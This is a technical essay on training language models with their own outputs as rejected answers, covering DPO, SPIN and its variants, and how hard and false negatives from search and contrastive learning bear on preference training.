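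Probabilities sum to one, so when one answer gains probability, the others together lose the same amount. Suppose a model has only two answers to a prompt, A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7, and its one parameter is the log-odds of A. The score of an answer, meaning the derivative of its log-probability with respect to that parameter, is 0.7 for A and −0.3 for B. Rejecting A therefore lowers the parameter more than rejecting B raises it. But the model writes B more often, so the two effects cancel on average, since 0.3 × 0.7 equals 0.7 × 0.3.

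The noise term has vanished, which leaves half the gradient of maximum likelihood. The factor of one half only changes the learning rate.

The noise distribution $q$ must be a separate copy of the model that stays fixed during differentiation. If $q$ shared parameters with $p_\theta$, the classifier would output one half for every sample, $V$ would be the constant −2 log 2, and its gradient would be zero. With a separate copy, $V$ still equals −2 log 2 at the start of every step, however good the model has become, so its value cannot be used to measure progress.

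### The first step of DPO

DPO behaves the same way. On the first step every pair has a weight of one half, so the gradient is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]\Big)$$

If the rejected answers are the model's own samples, the second expectation is their average score, which is zero. This leaves β/2 times the gradient of SFT on the chosen answers.

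This holds whether the rejected answers are good or bad. If the chosen answers and starting parameters are the same, using a thousand of a model's own honest answers as the rejected examples gives, on average, the same first training step as using a thousand of its lies.

Suppose again that one parameter sets a feature's log-odds. The average score of a set of answers is then the feature's share in that set minus its share in the model's own output. Subtracting the rejected average from the chosen one leaves the feature's share among chosen answers minus its share among rejected ones. In the earlier example, the model was honest in 50 percent of its answers and used style A in 10 percent, while the chosen source was honest in 80 percent and used style A in 90 percent. The first step therefore pushes honesty with a strength of 0.30 and style A with a strength of 0.80, the same as SFT would.

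When a judge picks the chosen and rejected answers in the same example, however, 80 percent of the chosen answers and 20 percent of the rejected ones are honest. The chosen answers push the model toward honesty with a strength of 0.30, the rejected answers add another 0.30, and style gets no push. The rejected answers contribute half of the push toward honesty because they are now the samples that lost the judge's comparison, rather than ordinary samples from the model.

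The cancellation requires unselected samples from the current, unaltered model. It fails if another model writes the rejected answers, if a reward model picks the worst of four, or if the developers sample at a reduced temperature, which favours the most probable tokens. In *SODA*, the cancellation is only approximate because the student goes through a round of SFT after writing its answers and before being trained to reject them.

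### Fresh rejections at every step

The first training step changes the model, so its earlier samples are out of date. Pan and colleagues studied a version of DPO that avoids this by sampling new rejected answers from the current model throughout training. The chosen answers stay fixed, and the reference policy remains the original model.

Their derivation replaces the weight $\sigma(z)$ with the straight line $1/2 + z/4$, which is accurate when the difference in rewards is small. The constant part gives the SFT gradient, as before. The sloping part multiplies each rejected answer's score by its implicit reward, and the average of that product is proportional to the gradient of a KL divergence. Treating the other corrections as small, they obtain

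$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big(\text{SFT loss} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

Rejecting the model's own current samples therefore leaves only a mild pull back toward the reference policy, with a coefficient of 0.05 at β = 0.1. Rejected answers sampled from the frozen reference policy have the opposite effect at low β, where the ideal solution moves away from that policy.

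The approximation can be inaccurate even when β is small, because implicit rewards are β times a log ratio, and log ratios grow with length. In the earlier example of two 200-token answers, a 5 percent change in each token's probability cut the weight from 0.5 to 0.12.

Pan and colleagues also compared the two methods in practice. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after SFT, they trained one copy with online DPO and another with more SFT. Both copies used the same chosen answers, which were the best-scoring of five candidates for each prompt. They ran the comparison on two datasets and averaged the results over three runs.

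| Benchmark | Before | More SFT, Open Assistant 2 | Online DPO, Open Assistant 2 | More SFT, UltraFeedback | Online DPO, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 12.7 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 35.8 | 37.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 62.1 | 60.4 | 60.6 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 74.3 | 71.5 | 71.8 | 74.1 | 74.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 46.9 | 47.5 | 57.1 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.8 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 79.7 |

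On Open Assistant 2, both methods lose points on the same two benchmarks, MMLU and IFEval. Online DPO scores higher in nine of the ten comparisons, but it leads by more than a point only in chat on UltraFeedback, where the gap is 1.8 points. The theory predicts this close match, though similar scores don't prove that two models give similar answers.

### SPIN as a two-player game

The best-known method built on self-generated rejections is SPIN, from 2024. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* presents it as a game between two versions of one language model. The opponent, the model from the previous round, writes answers meant to pass for demonstrations. The main player, the current model, is trained to distinguish these answers from the real demonstrations.

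In principle, each round has two moves. First, the main player finds a function $f$ that scores demonstrations higher than the opponent's answers, by minimising $\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x, y) - f(x, y'))]$, where $y$ is a demonstration, $y'$ is the opponent's answer, and $\ell(t) = \log(1 + e^{-t})$ is the logistic loss. A linear loss would also separate the two, but it has no lower limit, so training could drive the scores of the opponent's answers toward minus infinity. Second, the opponent changes to raise its own score under $f$, with a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for moving away from its previous version $p_t$. Its best response is $p_t \exp(f/\lambda)$, up to normalisation.

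The SPIN team merged the two moves by restricting $f$ to the form $\lambda \log(p_\theta/p_t)$. Put into the best response, this gives exactly $p_\theta$, so the model that has learned to tell the answers apart is already the next opponent. The loss for a round becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}{p_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

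This is the DPO loss with λ in place of β and demonstrations as the chosen answers. The previous model is the reference policy and also generates the rejected answers. After each round, the new model generates new answers to the prompts and the process repeats.

The paper's main theorem is that training stops only when the model matches the demonstrations. If the opponent's answers already have the same distribution as the demonstrations, the average margin is zero for any $f$. Because the logistic loss is convex, its average is then at least log 2, its value at a margin of zero. Leaving the model unchanged achieves this minimum. Conversely, if the two distributions differ, the current model is not the optimum for some λ. Both results assume that the model is flexible enough to reproduce the demonstrations.

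The theorem identifies where the model can stop changing, but it doesn't guarantee that training gets there. A second theorem gives the ideal result of one round, which is the DPO optimum with λ in place of β. In log-odds, each ideal round multiplies the remaining gap between the model and the demonstrations by $1 - 1/\lambda$. Below λ = 0.5, the gap changes sign and grows. In the earlier example, the model used semicolons in 10 percent of its answers and the demonstrations used them in 12 percent. At λ = 0.1, one ideal round would raise the model's rate to 46 percent, and a second would lower it to less than one answer in a hundred million. Actual runs stay far from each round's optimum, which damps these swings. The SPIN paper also advises raising λ as the model approaches the demonstrations.

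The experiments started with Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral 7B already trained with SFT on about 200,000 dialogues from the UltraChat dataset. SPIN used 50,000 prompts and answers from the same dataset. The model's average score on the six tasks of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 58.14 to 63.16, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation graded from 1 to 10, rose from 5.94 to 6.78. The first round added 2.66 points to the leaderboard average and the second added 1.32, after which the gains shrank toward zero. After two rounds, the model scored higher than one trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4.

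The SPIN paper acknowledges that a fixed set of human answers "inherently imposes a ceiling" on performance. In these experiments, though, the ceiling was another chatbot's performance rather than a human's, because Zephyr was learning to write like the dialogues in UltraChat, which were generated with OpenAI's models.

### When the model's answers get close to the demonstrations

Later work found SPIN unstable over several rounds. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated SPIN on the same starting model with 50,000 UltraChat examples. The average score over ten benchmarks rose from 38.56 to a peak of 41.14 in the third round, then fell to 40.62 by the fifth.

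They trace the problem to the margin in the loss. If the model writes an answer identical to the demonstration, the two terms in the margin are equal for any parameters. The loss for that pair is then constant, so every possible model is optimal for it and the loss does nothing to keep the model where it is.

This is true for identical texts, but long answers are seldom identical. If the answers differ and only their distributions match, the expected loss has a single best solution, which is to leave the model unchanged. The practical problem is probably a low ratio of signal to noise. As the model's distribution approaches that of the demonstrations, the expected gradient approaches zero, but each pair still pushes the model in some direction. With a finite dataset, the model can keep lowering the loss by memorising which of two equally good answers was rejected.

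*Triplets Better Than Pairs* raises a second objection. An implicit reward measures only how an answer's probability has changed, so the answer with the higher reward can still be the less probable one. This happened in nearly half of the training samples in the second round of SPIN.

That proportion doesn't by itself show a fault. A perfect imitator's own answers would be as probable as the demonstrations on average, so the demonstration would be less probable in about half of all pairs. But the demonstrations had a lower average log-probability than the model's own answers, which means the model was not yet imitating the demonstrations well.

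The proposed remedy, T-SPIN, changes the loss in two ways. It removes the reference policy, so that an answer's score is simply α times its log-probability. It also adds a third answer, $y_0$, written by the model as it stood before the first round:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{T-SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y')\big) + \gamma\,\ell\big(\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y') - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_0)\big)\Big]$$

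The first term trains the model to prefer demonstrations to the previous model's answers, and the second trains it to prefer the previous model's answers to the original model's. When the previous model's answers become hard to tell from the demonstrations, they still differ from the original model's, so the second term still gives a signal. The experiments used α = 1 and a weight γ of 0.1, except in the first round, when the previous and original models are the same and γ was zero.

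T-SPIN improved in every round and reached an average score of 43.47 across ten benchmarks, compared with 42.01 for SFT on all 200,000 examples. Almost 90% of its gain over the starting model came from two benchmarks, GSM8K (from 25.85 to 40.67) and IFEval (from 2.76 to 31.08). Without the second term, T-SPIN ended at 41.79.

The second term is an unusual preference pair that includes no demonstration. The model under training, or an earlier version of it, wrote both answers, and the label depends only on which version is newer. The term rewards the model for continuing in the direction it has already moved from its starting point, and it seems to help.

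Removing the reference policy has a drawback that doesn't show up in the benchmarks. The reasoning that gave the DPO optimum also shows that the first term alone is lowest when $\pi_\theta$ is proportional to $(p_{\text{data}}/p_t)^{1/\alpha}$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the demonstrations. If the previous model already matches the demonstrations, this ratio is 1 for every answer they might contain, so the ideal next model would make all of them equally probable, however far-fetched. T-SPIN would therefore change a model that already imitates the demonstrations perfectly. The equivalence with SFT also fails from the first step, because the weights depend on which answer is more probable and no longer start at one half.

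*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is closer to Goodfellow's approach. It replaces the margin with NCE's classification of single answers, using the previous model as the noise. If a demonstration and a generated answer are identical, the loss raises that answer's probability for one label and lowers it for the other. These effects balance at the previous model's probability, so the model does not change. β is effectively fixed at 1, and the optimum is the distribution of the demonstrations. With 7-billion-parameter models, the paper reports stable training over successive rounds and better results from 50,000 demonstrations than from SFT on 200,000. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a penalty on the square of the reward, which keeps the ideal reward within fixed bounds. It also reports improvements over earlier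 self-play methods.

### What the rejected answers add

If rejecting one's own samples is equivalent to SFT on the first step, it is odd that SPIN helps a model that has already had SFT on the same data. In the SPIN experiments, second and third epochs of SFT added less than a point, while SPIN added five points.

Other experiments have found a smaller advantage. In those of Wang, Sun and colleagues, two epochs of SFT on 50,000 examples gave an average of 40.65. SPIN had 39.84 after two rounds with the same number of examples, and its best round was half a point above SFT. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, ran SPIN on Llama 3.1 8B after SFT. The six-task leaderboard average rose from 63.93 to 64.82 in the first round and was 64.88 after the fourth. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, four rounds added 1.3 points.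 A gain of about one point seems more typical than five, though SPIN still helped where extra SFT had stopped helping.

Old rejected answers are the most likely source of this gain. As shown above, the first push on a feature is its share among the chosen answers minus its share among the rejected ones. Suppose 20 percent of the demonstrations and 20 percent of the current model's answers use bullet points, but 40 percent of its predecessor's answers did. If the current model wrote all the rejected answers, the push is zero. If the predecessor wrote half of them, 30 percent of the rejected answers use bullet points and the push is −0.10. The model already matches the demonstrations, so this push will make it use bullet points less often than they do.

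SPIN's official code uses such a mixture. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, point out that it draws rejected answers equally from the two previous versions of the model, while the published algorithm uses only the latest. They tested the difference on Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, with a variant called α-SPIN, whose reference policy blends the previous model with the original one. Blending in the original acts as an extra penalty for moving away from it.

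| Average on six tasks | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected answers from the latest version only | 46.63 | 46.57 | 46.69 |
| Rejected answers from the two latest versions | 46.65 | 47.19 | 47.60 |

Two further rounds against only the latest version added almost nothing to the scores, as one would expect from repeated SFT on the same answers. Scores kept rising when the opponent's answers also included older ones. These differences are under a point and come from one small model, so they are suggestive at best. The blended reference policy had to stay very close to the previous model. Scores barely improved from round to round when the original model had more than a fifth of the weight.

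Work by Li, Zhou and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their TPAW method uses the three latest versions of the model as opponents. On Llama, it reached an average score of 66.14. In tests on school mathematics, removing the older versions hurt performance more than removing any other component, but using more than three versions slightly lowered the scores.

Rejected answers also become outdated within a single round. SPIN samples them once and then trains for two epochs, which would be about 1,560 steps with 50,000 pairs and batches of 64. The cancellation is exact only on the first step. After that, the current model differs from the one that produced the rejected answers, and rejecting them pushes it away from that earlier model. The push weakens as the margin grows. A smaller β makes it last longer, because the log ratios have to become larger before the weight drops.

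Finite sampling has a further effect, starting on the first step. The average score of the model's own answers is zero, but SPIN draws only one answer per prompt in each round. Given the prompt, that answer is independent of the demonstration, so subtracting its score can't cancel any of the noise in the demonstration's score. On the first step, rejected answers therefore only add variance to the gradient. Using the same answers for a second epoch repeats the same sampling noise.

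DPO's fading weights may still help. SFT keeps raising the probability of every demonstration until the model has memorised it, while DPO gives a pair almost no weight once its margin is large. This may be why longer training within a SPIN round didn't lower the scores. No experiment here separates this effect from that of old rejected answers.

The push away from old answers can become stronger than the pull toward the demonstrations. In the fourth round of training, Li, Zhou and colleagues found that without TPAW's correction, the implicit reward of the demonstrations fell below zero and kept falling, on both UltraChat and school mathematics. This means the demonstrations were becoming less probable than they had been before the round, whereas the first step makes them more probable. TPAW counters this by multiplying a demonstration's reward by 6 whenever it is not positive.

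### What imitation can carry

In one example from the SPIN paper, the model appears at first to learn honesty. When asked how commuters in Southampton usually travel, the original model gave precise percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking, which it had probably made up. The demonstration response opens with a disclaimer about having no current data, then names buses. After one round of SPIN, the model also says it lacks the latest statistics, and it describes the options without numbers. In the same round, its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose by more than five points.

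The model may have become less likely to invent facts. It may also have learned that answers in this dataset often open with a remark about missing data and contain few percentages. Both changes make the demonstration more probable, so we can't distinguish them from the loss. That would require questions where the two changes lead to different answers, such as those where a disclaimer is out of place but the model might still invent a figure.

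Zeng and colleagues give a more hopeful account of learning from demonstrations. They treat both SFT and SPIN as special cases of inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring the reward an expert is pursuing. They argue that a model trained on such a reward can depart from the demonstrations in ways that still fit the expert's intent, which would be much closer to acquiring a value. But this depends on a reward that reflects the intent, and SPIN's reward is only the log ratio between two versions of the same model. Once the model matches the demonstrations, that reward is zero for every answer, honest or not. Until then, it reflects any remaining differences between the model and the demonstrations, including differences in style.

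A model can learn a value from the demonstrations only to the extent that they show it. If the answers about medicine are honest and the answers about history are careless, a model that imitates them well will reproduce both traits. Low β and old rejected answers can move the model beyond the demonstrations, but only in the ways that the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones.

For a model that is already aligned, the difference can be negative. Suppose the model is honest in 90 percent of its answers and the demonstrations are honest in 80 percent, perhaps because their author was more eager to please. The rejected examples then include the model's own honest answers, and the first step pushes honesty with a strength of 0.80 − 0.90, or −0.10, which makes the model less honest.

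## Hard, easy and false negatives

Research on search systems seems to offer a good reason for rejecting a model's own answers, but much of it assumes that the rejected examples are wrong, and an aligned model's own answers often aren't. The reason is that search models learn most from wrong examples that are hard for them to tell from right ones. A language model's own answers ought to be hard in this sense, since the model gives them high probability.

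### Four rejected answers to one question

In this research, a negative is an example that training pushes away from the right answer, which is the role of the rejected response in a preference pair. Suppose a prompt asks why we always see the same side of the Moon, and the chosen response says that the Moon turns on its axis once per orbit. Any of these could be the rejected response:

| Rejected response | Probability under the model | Bad answer? | Kind of negative |
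|---|---|---|---|
| "Moon lamp the seven of since." | Almost zero | Yes | Easy |
| "Bread rises because yeast gives off gas." | Very low | Yes | Easy |
| "The Moon doesn't rotate, so one side always faces us." | High | Yes | Hard |
| "The Moon spins exactly as fast as it circles the Earth." | High | No | False |

A negative is easy if the current model gives it a low score and hard if the model gives it a high one. A false negative is one that is as good as the positive. Difficulty depends on the model and can change during training, but whether a negative is false depends only on the answers. The model's score therefore can't distinguish hard negatives from false ones.

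The pairs also differ in what they can teach. A chatbot already avoids gibberish and changes of subject, so it has little to learn from the first two pairs. The third pair targets a mistake about the Moon's rotation. In the last pair, both answers are right, so the chatbot can learn only to prefer one wording to another.

### Why hard negatives help search models

Zhang and Stratos (2021), in *Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation*, explain the benefit with a calculation about gradients. Their task is entity linking, which means matching a phrase in a text to the right entry in a large catalogue. The model gives each entry $y$ a score $s_\theta(x, y)$ for the phrase $x$, and the scores determine probabilities:

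$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s_\theta(x, y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(s_\theta(x, y'))}$$

Ideally, training would minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right entry. But that requires scoring the whole catalogue at every step, so developers instead put the right entry on a shortlist with a few negatives and train the model to pick it out. This is a ranking version of noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), and Zhang and Stratos treat its gradient as a biased estimate of the cross-entropy gradient.

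Both gradients raise the right entry's score and lower the score of every entry by some amount. In the cross-entropy gradient, that amount is the entry's probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. In the shortlist gradient, it is $\gamma_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that the entry gets onto the shortlist and the model then picks it. The bias is the difference, added up over the catalogue:

$$b(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \big(p_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma_\theta(y \mid x)\big)\,\nabla s_\theta(x, y)\Big]$$

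Suppose a catalogue has 1,000 entries. The model gives the right entry a probability of 60 percent and a near miss 30 percent, and the others share the remaining 10 percent. The cross-entropy gradient over the full catalogue lowers the near miss with a strength of 0.30. If each step instead compares the right entry with one random wrong entry, the near miss is drawn about once in a thousand steps. Its probability within that pair is one third, so the average strength is only about 0.0003. If the wrong entry is drawn from the model's own distribution over wrong entries, the near miss is drawn three times out of four and the average strength is 0.25.

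To measure the bias on real data, Zhang and Stratos cut the catalogue to 128 entries so that they could compute the full gradient. For two trained models, they compared it with the average gradient from shortlists of eight. The table gives the length of the bias vector.

| Negatives | Model trained on the full loss (92% accuracy) | Model trained with random negatives (60% accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
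| Random | 16.33 | 166.38 |
| Half random, half hard | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| Hard | 0.68 | 0.09 |

Hard negatives also made the models more accurate. On AIDA, a benchmark with 5.9 million Wikipedia entries as candidates, accuracy rose from 82.40 percent with random negatives to 88.01 percent when half the negatives were hard. On Zeshel, which tests models on fictional worlds absent from their training data, the best system got 67.14 percent right, beating the previous record of 63.03. That system also had a better architecture, but with the architecture held fixed, hard negatives still raised the share of phrases whose correct entry was among the model's top 64 candidates from 81.80 to 84.87 percent.

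In one Zeshel passage about a character called Mehrunes Dagon, the word "destruction" refers to the sack of a city. The model trained on random negatives returned people, places and devices whose descriptions shared names with the passage. The model trained on hard negatives returned several violent events, including the right one. Zhang and Stratos suggest that matching names is enough to tell the right answer from random negatives but not from hard ones. If so, hard negatives help because they keep the model from relying on matching names.

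Zhang and Stratos also present a theorem relevant to self-generated rejections, but as stated it fails in a simple case. The theorem is that the bias is zero if the negatives are independent samples from the model and the model already matches the true distribution. Suppose entries A and B are right 90 and 10 percent of the time, and the model assigns them exactly those probabilities. With one negative, the shortlist is A and A 81 percent of the time, B and B 1 percent, and one of each 18 percent. When it has one of each, the model picks A nine times out of ten. So $\gamma(A)$ is 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.9, or 0.972, and training lowers A's score although the model is already correct. The proof leaves out the requirement that an entry be on the shortlist before the model can pick it.

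This bias hardly matters in entity linking, where each phrase has one right entry and the bias disappears as that entry's probability approaches 100 percent. It would matter for open-ended questions, which have many good answers. The usual correction subtracts from each entry's score the logarithm of its probability of being sampled as a negative. In the example, the corrected scores of A and B are equal, so the model picks at random from the shortlist and $\gamma(A)$ is 0.9, the correct value.

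### False negatives gather among the hard ones

Even in search, developers can't always be sure that the negatives are wrong. A collection may contain many passages that answer a query, but annotators mark only some of them. *ARHN* (2026) notes that unmarked relevant passages can produce conflicting gradients that push the model away from good content. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, had language models check the hard negatives in popular training sets and relabel the relevant ones. This improved two search models by 0.7 to 1.4 points on BEIR, a standard benchmark.

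The problem is worse in image recognition systems that learn without labels. They learn to place two altered copies of one photograph close together and other photographs further away. If the first photograph shows a dog, some of the others will show dogs too. Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, correct for this without finding out which ones. Let $\tau$ be the share of all images that belong to the same class as the first one. The distribution of images is then a mixture of same-class images $p^+$ and true negatives $p^-$, and we can solve for the second:

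$$p = \tau\, p^+ + (1 - \tau)\, p^- \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p^- = \frac{p - \tau\, p^+}{1 - \tau}$$

The loss depends on the negatives through the average of $\exp(\text{similarity})$, where similarity compares the model's representations of two images. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and this average is 11 for images of the same class and 1 for the rest. A random sample of images then has an average of 2. Subtracting the same-class contribution, a tenth of 11, leaves 0.9, and dividing by the 0.9 share of true negatives gives their average, 1. The method needs an estimate of $\tau$ and some known positives, and it uses the altered copies as those positives. It raised accuracy by 4.26 points on the image dataset STL10 and by about one point on ImageNet-100, where only about 1 percent of random negatives are false.

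*Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020) extends this by weighting each negative by $\exp(\kappa \times \text{similarity})$. (The paper calls κ β, which already has another meaning here.) At κ = 0 every negative counts equally, and as κ grows, the weight shifts to the hardest. On STL10, combining this weighting with the correction for false negatives gained 7.3 points over the standard method and 3.2 over the correction alone. After 60 passes through the data, the combination matched the results the standard method reached after 400.

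Weighting negatives by difficulty makes the problem of false negatives worse. In the example with ten classes, 10 percent of random negatives are false. At κ = 1, a same-class image has on average 11 times the weight of an image from a different class, so false negatives make up 55 percent of the total weight.

Robinson and colleagues trained four models on STL10: one with difficulty weighting, one with the correction, one with both and one with neither. Weighting and correction each improved on the standard method by a similar amount, and the combination did best. Normally, accuracy fell when κ became too large. When the researchers used true class labels to supply the positives, which makes the correction much more accurate, accuracy kept rising with κ until it levelled off. So harder negatives were better as long as the method could properly discount the false ones. *Filtering, Distillation,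 and Hard Negatives for Vision-Language Pre-Training* (Radenovic, Dubey and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar weighting for images and captions, with an added factor to allow for false negatives.

### The best noise isn't the most realistic

If harder negatives are better, the ideal ones might seem to be perfect imitations of the data. The finding of *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think*, mentioned earlier, contradicts this. Here the best noise is the one that gives NCE the smallest expected error when the total number of real and noise samples is fixed. For a model with one parameter θ, it has a simple formula in two limiting cases:

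$$p_{\text{noise}}(u) \;\propto\; p_{\text{data}}(u)\,\left|\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta} \log p_\theta(u)\right|$$

The second factor measures how much a sample's log-probability changes when the parameter changes. The best noise is therefore both plausible and informative about the parameter. For example, if we want to estimate the variance of a bell curve, the best noise has no samples at one standard deviation from the centre, because a slight change in the variance leaves the curve's height there unchanged. If the noise must also be a bell curve, and there are equal numbers of real and noise samples, the best variance for the noise is 3.84 times that of the data.

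To apply the formula to honesty, suppose the only parameter is the log-odds that an answer is honest, and 99 percent of the answers in the data are honest. An honest answer's log-probability then changes at a rate of 0.01 and a dishonest one's at −0.99. Multiplying the size of each rate by that kind of answer's share of the data gives 0.0099 for both, so half of the best noise would be dishonest, compared with 1 percent of the noise from a perfect imitator of the data.

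The results apply to very large sample sizes, and the experiments use models with one parameter. The formula also requires knowing the distribution we are trying to learn. Still, it shows that realism alone doesn't make a sample informative.

### Which results survive in preference training

DPO has the correction that Zhang and Stratos's theorem lacks. Its score for an answer, the implicit reward, already subtracts the log-probability under the reference policy. When the reference policy also writes the rejected answers, this is the repair described above, exactly so at β = 1. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, show that DPO is ranking NCE with a single negative. In their account, a rejected answer is a sample for estimating a normalising constant. They prove that the estimate of this constant's gradient is unbiased if the chosen answers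 follow the distribution

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \mu(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where μ is the source of the rejected answers. If that source is the reference policy and β is 1, the right side reduces to the trained model itself. The theorem therefore survives for self-generated rejections in a corrected form, but what it guarantees is that a model which already imitates the chosen source perfectly will, on average, stay put. It doesn't show that the chosen source is worth imitating.

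The comparison with the reference policy also changes which negatives count as hard. At the start of DPO, every pair has the same weight, whether the rejected answer is gibberish or a near miss. Later, a hard negative is one whose probability has risen relative to the reference policy, or fallen less than that of other answers. A search engineer would call a model's own answers hard because they are probable, but its old outputs needn't be hard in DPO's sense, however probable they were when it wrote them.

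Hard negatives in this second sense seem to help when a judge has ranked the answers. Chen, Liu and colleagues used prompts with seven ranked answers from various models. They used the top answer as the chosen one and dropped the runner-up to avoid mislabelled pairs. Picking the rejected answer at random gave Llama 3.1 8B a win rate of 60.3 percent on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, while favouring answers with high implicit rewards gave 63.8 percent. Always picking the lowest-scoring answer did worse and gave more variable results. However, each rejected answer in this experiment had been ranked below the chosen one on its content, and no such comparison is made when answers are rejected because of their origin.

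A model's own output can also be hard to distinguish from the correct answer by content but easy to distinguish in every other respect. The near miss about the Moon is a hard negative if the same author wrote the correct answer. But if the correct answer comes from a teacher that always opens with a heading, the model can tell the two apart without knowing anything about the Moon. Such pairs give the model the kind of shortcut that hard negatives are meant to remove. In entity linking, hard negatives shared names with the passage, so matching names no longer identified the right entry.

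The assumption that negatives are wrong fails more often as the model improves, so the pairs teach it less about correctness. Suppose every chosen answer is correct. If the model is right half the time, the first training step pushes it toward correctness with a strength of 0.50, the difference between the shares of chosen and rejected answers that are correct. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, the push is 0.10, and at 99 percent it is 0.01. But if the teacher and the model still differ in style as much as in the earlier example, the push toward the teacher's style stays at 0.80.

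Rejecting only an aligned model's hardest outputs, the answers it finds most probable, could produce more false negatives because those answers are likely to be among its better ones. Robinson and colleagues found this effect with images. Unselected samples are harmless on average at the first step because their effects cancel, and selection removes that cancellation.

Chuang's correction has an encouraging implication here, but only under a strong assumption. Suppose a share τ of the model's answers are good and have exactly the same distribution as the chosen answers, $\pi_w$, while the rest follow some distribution $p_{\text{bad}}$. The density ratio that DPO learns is then

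$$\frac{\pi_w}{\tau\,\pi_w + (1 - \tau)\,p_{\text{bad}}} = \frac{1}{\tau + (1 - \tau)\,p_{\text{bad}}/\pi_w}$$

This falls as $p_{\text{bad}}/\pi_w$ rises, so it ranks answers in the same order as a comparison with only the bad ones would. False negatives then weaken the signal without reversing it. But if the model's good answers don't look like the teacher's, the two no longer cancel. Subtracting a share of the teacher's answers, as Chuang's method would, leaves the model's good answers among those treated as bad.

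Methods for noisy preference labels run into a similar difficulty. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, assume that each label is wrong with some probability η below one half. They replace the DPO loss with

$$-\log \frac{e^{\Delta} + a}{e^{\Delta} + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1 - \eta}$$

where Δ is the margin. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks strongly against the label, and mislabelled pairs are often among them. At a margin of −5, DPO's weight is 0.99, while the corrected loss for an error rate of 20 percent has a weight of 0.02. The difference shows up in practice. On dialogue data with Llama 3.2 3B, flipping 40 percent of the labels cut DPO's win rate against the SFT model from 85.4 to 69.8 percent. With the corrected loss, the win rate fell only from 90.8 to 85.6 percent.

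The correction can handle error rates that vary from prompt to prompt, as long as each stays below one half. Labels by origin break this condition in the pairs that most need correcting, those where the student's answer is better than the teacher's, because a script that always prefers the teacher labels them wrongly every time. When the answers are equally good, there is no right label to recover. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) proposes using a small sample of human labels to correct a much larger set of labels from AI judges, which doesn't require assuming an error rate. Applying this to labels by origin would require someone to compare the content of at least some pairs.

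The result on optimal noise carries over to DPO least well. NCE's classifier includes the noise distribution, so changing the noise affects the precision of the estimate but not its target. DPO uses the reference policy in place of the noise distribution, so if developers take rejected answers from another source and keep the same reference policy, they change the target too. Suppose the model and the chosen source are both honest in 80 percent of their answers. If the rejected answers are the model's own, the ideal result at β = 1 is still 80 percent honest. If half of the rejected answers are dishonest, the ideal result is 94 percent honest. Developers may well want that increase, but it comes from changing the target, which the theorem doesn't cover.

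Finally, a search model learns only to score its candidates, whereas preference training changes the model that writes the answers. If a search model ranks a good passage too low, the passage is unchanged and a later update can restore its place. Zhang and Stratos prove that the highest-scoring wrong entries give the largest loss, and Robinson and colleagues prove that training against such worst cases yields tight, widely separated clusters of images. Neither result implies that a language model will still write well after training against its hardest negatives. Chen, Liu and colleagues swapped two tokens in chosen answers to create rejected answers that were almost identical. After DPO training on these pairs, Llama 3.1 8B had a win rate of 3.2 percent on Arena-Hard.

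## Experiments that change only the rejected answers

In the most direct test so far, Cai and colleagues trained student models of four sizes to write code. At every size, wrong programs from smaller models made better rejected answers than the student's own. The findings from search suggest the opposite, that a language model should learn more from rejecting its own wrong answers than from rejecting a much weaker model's.

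Researchers can attribute a result to the rejected answers only if they keep the prompts, the chosen answers and the starting model the same. Few experiments do this, and most of those that do measure coding or mathematics, where a test or an answer key can confirm that a rejected answer is wrong. Their results therefore concern a model's skills more than its values.

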